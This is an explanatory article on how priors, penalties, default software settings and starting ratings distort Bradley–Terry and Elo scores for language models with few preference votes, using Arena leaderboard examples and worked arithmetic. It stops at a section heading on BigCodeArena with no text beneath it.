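# How priors and defaults in sparse human preference data distort model evaluation and reward learning

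## How a few votes become a score

Human preference data record which of two answers a person preferred. AI developers collect them to rank language models and to train them. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A language model's score depends almost entirely on the votes when there are tens of thousands of them, but when there are only ten, or one, much of the score comes from assumptions made before voting began, such as a starting rating, a rule for ties, or a term in the fitting software that keeps scores near an average. Preference data are sparse when each item being scored has few votes, even if the total number of votes is large.

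### Blind votes and their two uses

The best-known source of such votes is Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena. A visitor types any question, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In the original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), visitors who could not decide at once could keep chatting until they had a winner, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because they saw no easy way to hold so many different people to one grading scale. The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, any votes cast after that do not count toward the rankings.

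A ranking gives each model a single score, and every vote on the model counts towards it, whether the question was about tax law or a birthday poem. Human comparisons are also used to train a reward model, a network that learns to score single answers so that developers can use its scores to train another model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses with the same formula, applied to models in the first case and to answers in the second. The data are much sparser for answers, since a model appears in thousands of votes and an answer typically appears in one.

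### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula gives each model a score s and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if A wins three votes for every one that B wins, the odds are 3 and the difference is ln 3, about 1.10. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929. It is now named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952, as Newman (2022) recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*.

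To find the scores from the votes, one asks how probable the observed votes would be under any given set of scores. That probability is the likelihood. It is a product with one factor for each vote, and its logarithm is a sum:

ℓ(s) = Σ wij · log P(i beats j)

where wij is the number of times i beat j. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this sum as large as possible. Suppose A beat B in three votes out of four. The likelihood is p³(1 − p), which peaks at p = 3/4, so the estimated difference is ln 3. With more models there is generally no closed formula, and a computer climbs to the peak by repeated small corrections. Only the counts matter. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, collapsed about 1.7 million Arena votes on 138 models into some 22,000 distinct combinations of pair and outcome, each with a count attached, and could fit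 the same model to those.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and the votes cannot determine the overall level. Analysts choose it by convention, setting one model's score to zero or making all scores sum to zero. This particular choice is harmless because no vote could be evidence against it.

The model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared, which is less harmless. Say A beat B by three votes to one, B beat C by three to one, and nobody compared A with C. The two score differences add up to 2 ln 3, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A would win 90% of votes against C. This is how a few hundred scores can predict results for tens of thousands of pairs. It works only if people's preferences fit a single order. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce a pattern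 in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock–paper–scissors. The model is therefore itself an assumption made before the votes, and its predictions depend more on that assumption where there are few direct comparisons.

Leaderboards usually print the scores in Elo points, a scale from chess on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. The conversion is

Elo difference = 400 · log10(odds) = (400 / ln 10) · (sA − sB)

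so one unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points. A record of two wins to one comes to 120 points, three to one to 191, and nine to one to 382. Arena also adds 1,000 so that the numbers resemble chess ratings, a rescaling that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call "purely cosmetic". It helps to convert back when reading a table. On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking by 7 points, which means that the model should win about 51 votes in 100 against the runner-up.

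### Why millions of votes can still be sparse

That ranking rested on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models (Arena, 2026). Those models form 90,951 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 102 votes.

Votes are spread very unevenly across models because new models start with none, older ones have had years to collect them, and the site does not draw all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues described a rule that favoured the pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weighted each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so a vote on a rarely drawn pair counted for more. For example, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, put Gemini 4 Carbon in first place for 9 to 15 November with 1,526 points, and in the Arena table with that score at the top, the leader has 4,273 votes.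 One older model has 194,909, and another has 819.

Ranking models within a single category or language divides the votes further. In one of Arena's category tables, the first-place model has 605 votes and a lower-ranked one has 293. The 2024 data held 243,329 votes on 50 models. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. Two percent is under 4,900 votes, and 50 models form 1,225 pairs, so a separate ranking for German or Russian speakers would have had, on average, fewer than four votes per pair.

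There are even fewer votes per person. Those votes came from 90,051 users, so someone who wanted to know which model suits a particular user would have had an average of 2.7 votes to go on.

Reward training data has the fewest labels, often one per pair of answers. On Arena, for example, each visitor writes a question and the models generate new answers to it, so usually no second person judges the same two answers.

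### Three wins and no losses

Take a new model that has won its first three votes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let its opponents all have long records and a score of zero. The probability of three straight wins is then P³, where P is the chance of winning one vote, and it depends on the new model's score like this:

| Score (log-odds) | Elo points above opponents | Chance of winning one vote | Probability of three wins in three |
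|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 174 | 73.1% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 347 | 88.1% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 521 | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| 5 | 869 | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 1,737 | 99.995% | 99.99% |

The last column keeps rising, so a higher score always fits the three votes slightly better and no finite score is best. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore infinite, which puts the model at the top of the ranking, above a rival with 999 wins and one loss against the same opponents. By the same argument, a model with three losses and no wins gets a score of minus infinity. In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) works through the case of a player with five wins and no losses. Glickman argues that the infinite estimate faithfully summarizes the likelihood but is rarely a satisfactory prediction, because five games do not justify a win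 probability of exactly one.

Such a record can easily happen by chance. A model as good as its opponents wins its first three votes one time in eight, and loses all three equally often. Of a hundred such newcomers with three votes each, about 25 would start with a score of plus or minus infinity.

A computer does not always print infinity, and the finite score it prints instead can be more misleading. Zermelo's original procedure repeatedly updates the strength, exp(s), until it settles. Newman shows that this takes infinitely many rounds for an unbeaten competitor. In the example above, the new model's strength starts at 1 and grows by 1 each round. After 100 rounds it is 101, which is 802 Elo points above the opponents. After 1,000 rounds it is 1,001, or 1,200 points above them. The same three votes therefore give scores about 400 points apart, depending only on when the software is set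 to stop, and nothing in the output would alert a reader to this.

With three wins and one loss, the score drops from infinity to 191 points. But one win and one loss for every model is not always enough to determine finite scores. Zermelo in 1929 and L. R. Ford in 1957 showed that a single finite set of scores exists only if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won every vote against C and D. All four models have both wins and losses, yet the gap between the two pairs is infinite. If the two pairs had never met, the votes would not determine the gap between them.

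Newman states the same condition in terms of chains of wins. From any model, it must be possible to reach any other through a chain in which each model has beaten the next. Large leaderboards with long records easily meet this condition, but a new entrant, a small category or a single user's votes may not. Nobody can know for certain before the votes are collected whether the condition will hold, because it depends on the results as well as on which models were compared. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) addresses this difficulty.

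### Priors, penalties, shrinkage and defaults

The usual remedy is to add information that did not come from the votes. A prior is a distribution over scores that the analyst assumes before seeing any votes, for instance that most models lie within a few hundred Elo points of the average. A penalty is a term in the fit that discourages large scores. The most common kind uses squares, and the computer then maximises

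ℓ(s) − λ · Σ si²

where λ, a number of zero or more, sets the strength of the penalty. The two ideas come to the same thing here. As Glickman notes, the scores that maximise this expression are also the most probable scores under independent normal (Gaussian) priors centred at zero. A larger λ corresponds to a narrower prior. Angelopoulos and colleagues included a penalty of this general type in their extension of Arena's method, to prevent overfitting and to make the solution unique when samples are few.

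Any λ above zero gives the unbeaten newcomer a finite score. Raising that score from zero to infinity increases the log-likelihood of three wins from ln(1/8) to 0, a gain of 2.08. The penalty grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds that gain. The score at which this happens depends on λ, and three votes contain very little information about what λ should be.

Shrinkage is the resulting pull of an estimate towards the centre of the prior. It is stronger when a model has few votes, because the log-likelihood has one term per vote, while the penalty on the model's score is the same however many votes there are. With the same three-to-one split, 400 votes therefore carry a hundred times as much weight against that penalty as four votes.

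A default is a value or rule that applies unless someone changes it. Examples include the value of λ in a software package, the number of rounds before an algorithm stops, and the minimum of 1,000 votes that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets before a model may enter the leaderboard (the model with 819 votes falls below that minimum). A default can act as an assumption about how good a model is, even if it doesn't look like one. The stopping rule in the example above did this when it placed the newcomer 802 points above its opponents.

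Leaving the penalty out is also a choice of prior, as Newman explains. Plain maximum likelihood gives the same answer as a prior that is flat over all scores from minus to plus infinity. This prior treats a gap of 50,000 Elo points as just as plausible as a gap of 50. Almost all of its weight lies on absurdly large gaps, because any finite range is a vanishing fraction of an infinite line. An unbeaten record does not rule such gaps out.

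Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale. Newman's preferred alternative is flat over the chance of beating an average competitor, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On the scale of scores, this prior is a bell-shaped curve with about 99.4% of its weight within 1,000 Elo points of the average. Either prior can be described as expressing ignorance. The choice between them barely affects the score of the model with 194,909 votes, but the newcomer with three wins gets a finite score only under Newman's prior.

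## What a prior or penalty does to a short record

One equation fixes where a penalty puts the score of the newcomer with three wins. Keep the opponents at a score of zero, as before, and let a model have w wins in n votes. Give its score s a normal prior centred at zero with variance v. The quantity to maximise is then

w · log P(s) + (n − w) · log(1 − P(s)) − s²/(2v)

where P(s) is again the chance of winning one vote. (The λ of the previous section equals 1/(2v).) At the peak the slope is zero. The first two terms together have slope w − n·P(s) and the last has slope −s/v, so

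w − n · P(s) = s/v

The left side is the model's actual wins minus the wins its score predicts. Without a penalty, v is infinite and the right side is zero, so the predicted wins must equal the actual wins. With a penalty, the score stops rising when it still predicts s/v fewer wins than the model has.

For three wins in three votes and v = 1, the equation becomes 3 − 3·P(s) = s. The solution is s = 0.88, or 153 Elo points, which implies a 71% chance of winning the next vote.

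When a record is not far from even, a simpler formula does almost as well. Near zero, P(s) is roughly 1/2 + s/4, and substituting this gives

s ≈ (score without a penalty) × n / (n + 4/v)

So the prior has about the same effect as adding 4/v votes, half wins and half losses. With v = 1, that is four extra votes, so a model with four real votes keeps half of its unpenalised score, and a model with 400 keeps 99%.

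### Pseudo-votes

The same idea works without any calculus if the analyst simply adds the extra votes to the data. Glickman gives every competitor ρ wins and ρ losses against a "phantom player" whose score stays at zero. Against opponents at zero, the score is then

s = ln((w + ρ) / (n − w + ρ))

Glickman shows that, for small scores, adding ρ wins and ρ losses matches a squared penalty with ρ = 2/v, so adding two wins and two losses corresponds to v = 1. This changes the newcomer's 3–0 record to 5–2, which gives 159 Elo points, compared with 153 under the squared penalty.

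Pseudo-votes also make the strength of a prior easier to argue about. Glickman suggests asking how likely a competitor should be to win again after a single win, if nothing else is known. With ρ wins and ρ losses added, that probability is (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ). Someone who thinks it should be about 60% should choose ρ = 2, while someone who thinks it should be 99% should choose ρ = 1/98.

The two methods' scores diverge for extreme records, because the squared penalty grows with the square of the score while the phantom-player penalty grows roughly in a straight line. After 300 wins and no losses, a model gets 737 points with the squared penalty (v = 1) and 872 with the phantom player (ρ = 2).

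### Nine wins in ten against 160 in 200

Suppose models A and B have faced the same opponents, each of which has a score of zero. A has 9 wins and 1 loss, and B has 160 wins and 40 losses.

Without a prior, each score is the logarithm of the odds. A gets ln 9 = 2.20, or 382 Elo points, and B gets ln 4 = 1.39, or 241 points, so A leads by 141 points.

With v = 1, A's equation is 9 − 10·P(s) = s. The solution is s = 1.24, where the model predicts a 77.6% win rate, or 7.76 wins, which is 1.24 short of nine. B's equation is 160 − 200·P(s) = s, and the solution is s = 1.34, where the model predicts 158.66 wins. B now leads by 234 points to 216, although the votes are the same 210 as in the fit without the prior. The prior lowers A's score by 166 points and B's by 7.

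The two models change order at one prior width. When their scores are equal, they have the same P and the same s/v, so 9 − 10P = 160 − 200P. This gives P = 151/190, or 79.5%, a common score of 235 points, and v = 1.29, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 197 Elo points.

| Prior variance v | Standard deviation (Elo points) | A, 9–1 | B, 160–40 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87 | 108 | 215 | B |
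| 1 | 174 | 216 | 234 | B |
| 1.29 | 197 | 235 | 235 | tie |
| 4 | 347 | 309 | 239 | A |
| 10.6 | 566 | 348 | 240 | A |
| infinite | flat | 382 | 241 | A |

B's score changes by 26 points across the table and A's by 274. Which model is better therefore depends mostly on how far apart models usually are. If gaps of several hundred points are common, a 90% win rate is ordinary and A should rank first. B should rank first if most models are close together, because A's record is then more likely to include some luck. A model that truly wins 80% of its votes, as B seems to, wins at least nine of its first ten 38% of the time.

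*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-ranked model was winning only 58% of votes against the twentieth, a gap of 56 Elo points. The 16 models that Chiang and colleagues listed in December 2023 ranged from 1,016 to 1,217 points, with a standard deviation of about 45. A prior with that standard deviation would put A at 40 points and B at 170. But B's raw score of 241, which 200 votes support, would then be more than five standard deviations from the prior's mean. A prior width taken from a group of similar models is too narrow for a leaderboard that also includes much weaker or much stronger ones.

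B's 18-point lead at v = 1 is fragile: two more straight wins would put A back in front.

Shrinkage can reverse an order like this only because the vote counts differ. If two models have the same prior and the same number of votes against the same opponents, the one with more wins scores higher at every v.

### Which priors treat all models alike

A reasonable-looking alternative to the normal prior can reverse the order. Newman's preferred prior is flat over the chance of beating an average competitor, which is equivalent to adding one win and one loss against that competitor. It puts A ahead, 280 to 238. Adding more of these pseudo-votes changes the order at about 1.8 wins and 1.8 losses.

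Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, set out four conditions for a prior in a rating system that should depend only on results. Whelan wrote about sports teams, but the conditions carry over to language models directly:

- Swapping two models' labels should leave the prior unchanged.
- Swapping winning and losing should leave it unchanged too, so that asking voters for the worse answer gives the same ranking upside down.
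- The prior should be a proper distribution, with a total probability of one.
- Removing a model that has no votes should not change the prior for the models that remain.

Most of the priors that statisticians have proposed fail one of these.

| Prior | What it assumes | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (Haldane) | Every score is equally plausible | Proper distribution |
| Dirichlet | Strengths, exp(s), are shares of a fixed total | Swapping winning and losing |
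| Jeffreys | Weight follows the information that votes would carry | Removing a model |
| Maximum entropy | Win probabilities are spread as evenly as the model allows | Removing a model |
| Conjugate (Davidson and Solomon, adjusted to meet the other conditions) | Equal imaginary results between every pair | Removing a model |
| Independent normal | Each score comes from the same bell curve | None |
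| Independent generalised logistic | Equal imaginary wins and losses against an average opponent | None |

The last condition is the least obvious and the one that matters most on a growing leaderboard. Whelan gives an example with the Jeffreys prior. Two teams are due to play each other twice. If they are the only teams, the prior gives a 25% chance that they will win one game each. If a third team is added that plays nobody, the chance falls to about 22%.

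Pseudo-votes can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Besides the phantom player, Glickman describes a version that adds a fraction δ of a win and of a loss between every pair of competitors, which is equivalent to the conjugate prior in the table. If δ is 0.01, each model on a board of 50 receives 0.49 imaginary wins and as many losses. On a board of 427, it receives 4.26 of each. If the other models are all at zero, A leads B on the small board and B leads A on the large one, although neither has received a new vote. The phantom player avoids this because it adds the same amount to each model's record however many others join.

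Both families of priors that pass Whelan's conditions still need a width, which the conditions don't determine. The logistic family is equivalent to adding games against the phantom player. Whelan mentions a rating system for American college hockey that used half a win and half a loss, a setting that would favour A.

### Where the centre lies

So far the prior has pulled every score towards zero, which has been the strength of the opponents. On a real leaderboard, zero is the average score of all the models. If we add the equation above across all models, the left sides cancel because each vote is a win for one model and a loss for another, so the penalised scores must sum to zero. Course notes from Stanford make the same point for a least-squares version of the model and compare the effect to regression to the mean.

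The average counts each model once, however old it is. On a board with hundreds of retired models, a strong new entrant is pulled towards a level that its developer may have passed years ago. An analyst could instead centre the prior on m, the average of the model's own family, and solve

w − n · P(s) = (s − m)/v

Suppose A's family averages 174 points above the board average. With v = 1, A's score rises from 216 to 284, and A passes B again if B's centre stays at zero. A family advantage of 48 points would be enough for A to pass B.

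Whether a family centre is fair depends on the purpose of the score. It violates Whelan's first condition, and Whelan calls prior information that distinguishes between teams inappropriate in a rating system. A buyer who only wants the best forecast has no reason to ignore a developer's record. But a family centre would reward established developers before anyone had voted on their new models, and give them a reason to keep weaker models off the leaderboard. Hays and colleagues note that producers now routinely submit models with no chance of ranking near the top.

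The centre of a prior can also come from other information. *Polyrating* (2024) describes a rating system that finds the most probable scores under a prior and can draw on existing benchmark results. This cut the cost of human evaluation by up to 41% for new models and up to 77% for new tasks. The saving is real only to the extent that benchmark results match voters' preferences, and the score of a model with few votes will largely reflect its benchmark results.

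### Estimating the width from the votes

The prior's width can be estimated from the data instead of guessed, because a large set of votes contains evidence about how much models differ, even if each model has only a few votes. This is called empirical Bayes. In its standard form, the analyst calculates how probable the full set of votes is under each possible width, averaging over every set of scores the prior allows, and picks the width that makes the votes most probable. With p models, this average is an integral in p dimensions.

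Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, found a shortcut that only needs counting. Take two votes on the same model against different opponents. If models barely differ, winning the first vote says almost nothing about the second. If they differ a lot, the two results tend to agree. Let c be the number of such pairs of votes that agree, d the number that disagree, and τ = (c − d)/(c + d). The estimated prior variance is

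v = sin(πτ/2) / (1 − 2 sin(πτ/2))

This is on the scale of the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. If 60% of pairs agree, τ is 0.2 and v is 0.81. A model one standard deviation above average then beats an average model 82% of the time, a gap of about 260 Elo points. If 52% agree, one standard deviation is about 75 points. In the A and B example, leaderboards with these two agreement rates would have different leaders.

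The count is unreliable in small samples. If chance brings agreement down to 50%, the estimated width is zero and every model gets the same score. Varin and Firth therefore add one imaginary agreeing pair and one imaginary disagreeing pair for each competitor, so their method still makes a small assumption.

They tested the method on 28 seasons of English Premier League football (10,640 matches). For each season they fitted the model to the first 10 to 30 weeks and predicted the rest. After 10 or 15 weeks, scores without a penalty very often predicted worse than a naive forecast based only on the long-run shares of home wins, draws and away wins. Penalised scores predicted substantially better. In ten weeks each team plays ten matches, about as many as in A's record. In simulations the shortcut predicted about as well as cross-validation, and it still worked well when a few competitors were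 much stronger or weaker than a normal prior would suggest.

Cross-validation is the more common way to choose the width. The analyst fits the model to, for example, nine-tenths of the votes, checks how well it predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this for different widths. Glickman did this for the 2025 Major League Baseball season, when each of the 30 teams was scheduled to play 162 games. The best setting was 40 wins and 40 losses against the phantom player, which is a prior standard deviation of only 39 Elo points. This lowered the Milwaukee Brewers' score from 0.386 to 0.258. The approximate formula gives the same figure, 0.386 × 162/(162 + 80) = 0.258. So 162 games can still be a short record if the competitors are close enough in strength.

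The choice of votes to hold out also matters. If the aim is to predict results for new entrants, Glickman advises holding out every game played by some of the competitors. Holding out random games mostly tests how well the model predicts results for competitors already in its training data. Glickman also warns that very small data sets may not contain enough information to determine the width. The analyst then has to choose it by judgment, or try several values and see whether the conclusion changes.

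### Penalties in real leaderboard code

A software default often sets the width of the prior. Many analysts fit Bradley–Terry scores with the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The documentation for *LogisticRegression* includes a warning that it applies a penalty by default. The default setting, C = 1, subtracts half the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1 on each coefficient. Users do not always notice the penalty. In a mailing-list post titled *LogisticRegression*, Mueller (2019) replied to a user who could match the library's results only after adding a penalty with λ = 1 to his own program. Another user complained on the scikit-learn issue tracker that the default was "not at all obvious" to people coming from other libraries.

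Arena's early code used this default. The ranking script was part of FastChat, the open-source project behind the site, and a copy is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. In that copy, the function compute_elo_mle_with_tie calls the logistic regression without turning off the penalty, even though the "mle" in its name stands for maximum likelihood estimation.

The prior's width in Elo points depends on how the script prepares its inputs. For each vote, the script enters +ln 10 for one model and −ln 10 for the other, and it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 to get Elo points. A standard deviation of 1 on a coefficient is therefore 400 Elo points. The script also enters every vote twice so that it can count a tie as one win and one loss. This doubles the weight of the votes but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as doubling the prior variance. Relative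 to the votes actually cast, the prior's standard deviation is 400 × √2, or about 566 Elo points.

That is the second-to-last row of the A and B table, with v = 10.6. A prior this wide has about as much weight as 0.4 of a vote. It made practically no difference to the models on the December 2023 list, which all had more than 1,000 votes. But it would have determined the score of the newcomer with three wins, putting it at about 430 points against opponents at zero.

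If the programmer had entered +1 and −1 and each vote once, the same default would have given the prior a standard deviation of 174 points, and B would have led A. People don't ordinarily think of input coding or vote weights as assumptions about how much language models differ. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing in an unpenalised fit, but in a penalised one it makes the prior ten times weaker relative to the votes.

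Later versions switched the penalty off. A newer copy of the function on Hugging Face sets penalty=None, as does the notebook code reprinted by bryanyzhu in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*. Arena has since moved to a new package, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduced as the code behind all its leaderboards, and in 2026 Hays and colleagues described the site's method as plain maximum likelihood. Scikit-learn deprecated the penalty argument in version 1.8 and will remove it in version 1.10. Anyone still using the old script who deletes penalty=None to get rid of the warning will bring the default penalty back. Setting C=np.inf instead keeps it off.

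Other projects add a penalty deliberately. TTS Arena, where listeners compare computer-generated voices, explains in *Ranking* that it shrinks scores slightly towards the average to keep the ratings of unbeaten models finite. It expects the effect to disappear within a few hundred votes, and separately keeps models with very few votes off the leaderboard. With a prior worth four votes, a model with 300 votes would lose a little over 1% of its score.

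Arena's extended model, which can rank tools and frameworks alongside the language models that use them, uses a different penalty. It multiplies λ by the size of the whole list of scores, usually measured as either the sum of their absolute values or the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum of absolute values pulls every score toward zero with the same force, however small the score, so a model with a short record can end up with a score of exactly zero. With this penalty and λ = 2, the newcomer with three wins would be rated exactly average, while A would get 147 points and B 230.

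The stopping rule that moved an unbeaten newcomer by 400 points makes little difference when records are long. In 2024 eduagarcia, in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, asked why Arena's published scores differed slightly from those its notebook produced. The Arena team traced the difference to the solver's tolerance, which controls how close to the peak the software must get before it stops. The team then refitted 511,252 votes with no penalty and a stricter tolerance. None of the five models shown moved by more than 0.44 points, and all five kept their places. Claude 3 Opus went from 1,254.64 to 1,254.40, and the runner-up, a version of GPT-4, went from 1,251.88 to 1,251.44.

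## Starting ratings and entry rules for new models

Online Elo, the method Arena launched with in May 2023, updates the ratings after every vote, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Online Elo therefore needs a rating for a new model before anyone has voted on it. Usually every new model gets the same round number, such as 1,000.

### How online Elo changes a rating

Suppose a newcomer at 1,000 meets a model rated 1,200. The first step is to calculate the expected result E, which is the newcomer's chance of winning if both ratings are right:

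E = 1 / (1 + 10^((1,200 − 1,000)/400)) = 0.24

After the vote, the newcomer's rating changes by K · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the newcomer's expected score, and K is a number set by the site's operators. With K = 32 and E = 0.25, a win adds 24 points and a loss takes away 8. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If the newcomer is really as good as its opponent, the opponent loses 24 points for a defeat when it should lose only 16.

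The same formula shows how long the starting rating persists. Let R be the newcomer's current rating and R* the rating that matches its true win rate. On average, a vote changes R by K times the difference between the true chance of winning and the expected one. Against opponents of similar strength, each Elo point is worth ln(10)/1600, or about 0.14 percentage points, of win probability. The average change is then

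K · ln(10)/1600 · (R* − R)

so each vote closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. With K = 4 that fraction is 0.58%, and half the gap is still there after about 120 votes. A model that starts at 1,000 and deserves 1,100 would on average have reached only 1,050 by then.

| K | Votes until half the gap is left | Gap left after 100 votes | Lasting random error (standard deviation, Elo points) |
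|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 481 | 87% | 9 |
| 4 | 120 | 56% | 19 |
| 16 | 30 | 10% | 37 |
| 32 | 15 | 1% | 53 |

A large K quickly reduces the influence of the starting rating, but it reduces the influence of old votes just as quickly. With K = 32, a rating is never more precise than a Bradley–Terry score based on about 42 votes, even if the model has thousands (last column).

These figures assume that the opponents' ratings are already accurate and that the contests are fairly even. When one side wins 90% of the time, each vote closes the gap almost three times more slowly.

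### The order of the votes

Since recent votes count for more, the same record can produce different ratings depending on the order of the votes. With K set to 32, a newcomer with ten wins and ten losses against opponents who stay at 1,000 ends at 952 if the wins come first and 1,048 if the losses do. A Bradley–Terry fit without a penalty would give it 1,000 in both cases.

Many researchers were ranking language models this way when *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the order of votes mattered. It simulated 1,000 votes between two models and shuffled them into as many as 10,000 orders, starting both models at 1,400 each time. When the better model won 60% of votes, the ratings were stable. When it won 51%, a single ordering often put the weaker model ahead, and a higher K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings gave stable results.

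The same pattern appeared in human votes on answers to 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL beat a smaller Flan-T5 model 64% to 36% and stayed ahead at every setting. Votes between two versions of Dolly split 51% to 49%, and which one ranked higher depended on K and on the shuffle.

Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of the starting rating. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. These win rates imply ratings of about 1,468 for A, 1,461 for B and 1,270 for C. With K = 1, however, the average over 100 orderings put B first with 1,454 points and A second with 1,434. Boubdir and colleagues attribute the wrong order to updates that were too slow, and none of the three models had reached its implied rating. B rose by beating C, but A lagged behind because it could rise only through its nearly even contests with B. With K = 16, the average order was correct.

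### Why Arena switched to a Bradley–Terry fit

Arena ran into these problems soon after it started. Its first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. Chiang and colleagues reported that the ratings varied considerably, and they looked for a K that would keep them stable but still let new models climb quickly. They settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. This steadied the scores, but the confidence intervals they calculated from the shuffles were too wide.

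In December 2023, Arena replaced online Elo with a Bradley–Terry fit. Online Elo suits chess because it can follow players as they improve or decline and doesn't need a central record of every game. Arena needed neither feature, since it had the full voting history and mostly ranked models that did not change. The new scores were close to the old average Elo scores, and the ranking was almost the same. The confidence intervals improved most, becoming wider for new models with few votes.

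The fit still assumes that a model stays the same. A company can change a model without changing its name, so Arena began listing dated versions separately. GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions had shared one rating under the old system. Listed separately, they scored 1,201 and 1,152 respectively.

### Ratings with their own uncertainty

Another solution is to keep updating after each vote but make the size of the update depend on how much is known about the model. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), Glickman wrote that Elo's fundamental weakness is treating all ratings as equally precise. His Glicko system gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, which is the standard deviation of the estimate. Glicko-2 adds a volatility, which lets the rating move faster after erratic results. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) lists the usual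 starting values as 1,500 for the rating, 350 for the deviation and 0.06 for the volatility.

A deviation of 350 Elo points is a wide prior, almost the same as the prior with v = 4 in the previous section, and it carries about as much weight as one vote. A newcomer's first win over an average opponent with a well-established rating adds about 175 points, as if K were 350. Once the deviation falls to 50, the same win adds about 7 points.

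*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) used Glicko to rank language models that play chess against each other. It started every model at 1,500 with a deviation of 350, and listed only models whose deviation had fallen to 100 or less, which took about 30 games. A deviation of 100 leaves a 95% interval of almost 200 points either way. *ChessArena* also never let the deviation fall below 50. This floor makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but for a fixed model it keeps K at about 14 however many games are played, so early games lose influence and some random error always remains.

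Microsoft's TrueSkill, built for online games on the Xbox, treats each player's skill as a normal distribution. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel set the default mean to 25 and the standard deviation to 25/3. On this scale, a player one standard deviation above average beats an average player 92% of the time, which is a gap of about 430 Elo points. They also noticed that when new players kept losing their first few games, the whole population drifted below the starting mean, which meant the default was too high for the people joining. On a leaderboard for language models, the default is more likely to be too low, because new models are often better than the average old one.

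*Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) plots the Elo and TrueSkill ratings of all players from the test phase of the game Halo 2. The Elo ratings were still bunched around the starting value, while the TrueSkill ratings had spread out. The two distributions only began to look alike among players with at least 50 games. Someone reading the Elo chart as a measure of skill would have concluded that most players were about equally good, when most had not played enough games for their ratings to move far from the starting value.

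The evidence for tracking uncertainty is less clear for language models. For *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed three sets of Arena votes in order and predicted each result before updating the ratings. Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate than Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley–Terry, which were nearly tied. But the online Bradley–Terry version does not track uncertainty either, and after a win or a loss it uses the same update as Elo in different units. Elo's lower accuracy may therefore be due more to the chosen K than to its lack of uncertainty tracking.

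### Sorting by the lower bound

A rating system that estimates the uncertainty in each model's rating can also use it to rank the models. TrueSkill's leaderboards sorted players by their mean minus three standard deviations. A newcomer has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, which gives a score of 25 − 3 × 8.33 ≈ 0. An established player with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 scores 22. Herbrich and colleagues chose this rule so that only players who were almost certainly very good could reach the top.

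TTS Arena also sorts by the lower bound of each rating's confidence interval, though it displays the rating itself. Suppose an old model has 10,000 votes, a new one has 100, and both are rated 1,500. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a ranking system for AI agents, gives the smallest possible 95% margin as about 681/√n Elo points for n votes in a direct comparison. If we use this margin for each model's own interval, the old model's lower bound is 1,493 and the new model's is 1,432. The new model would need a rating of 1,561 to tie with the old one, which corresponds to winning about 59% of votes between them.

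Sorting by a lower bound pushes every newcomer down, whereas shrinkage pulls weak newcomers up. It suits a buyer who wants to avoid a bad choice, but not someone looking for the best model, because the best one may be new. Arena sorts by the score itself and also shows the rank spread, which is the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The same votes could therefore put a new model first on Arena and well down the list on a site that sorts by the lower bound.

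### BigCodeArena's fallbacks

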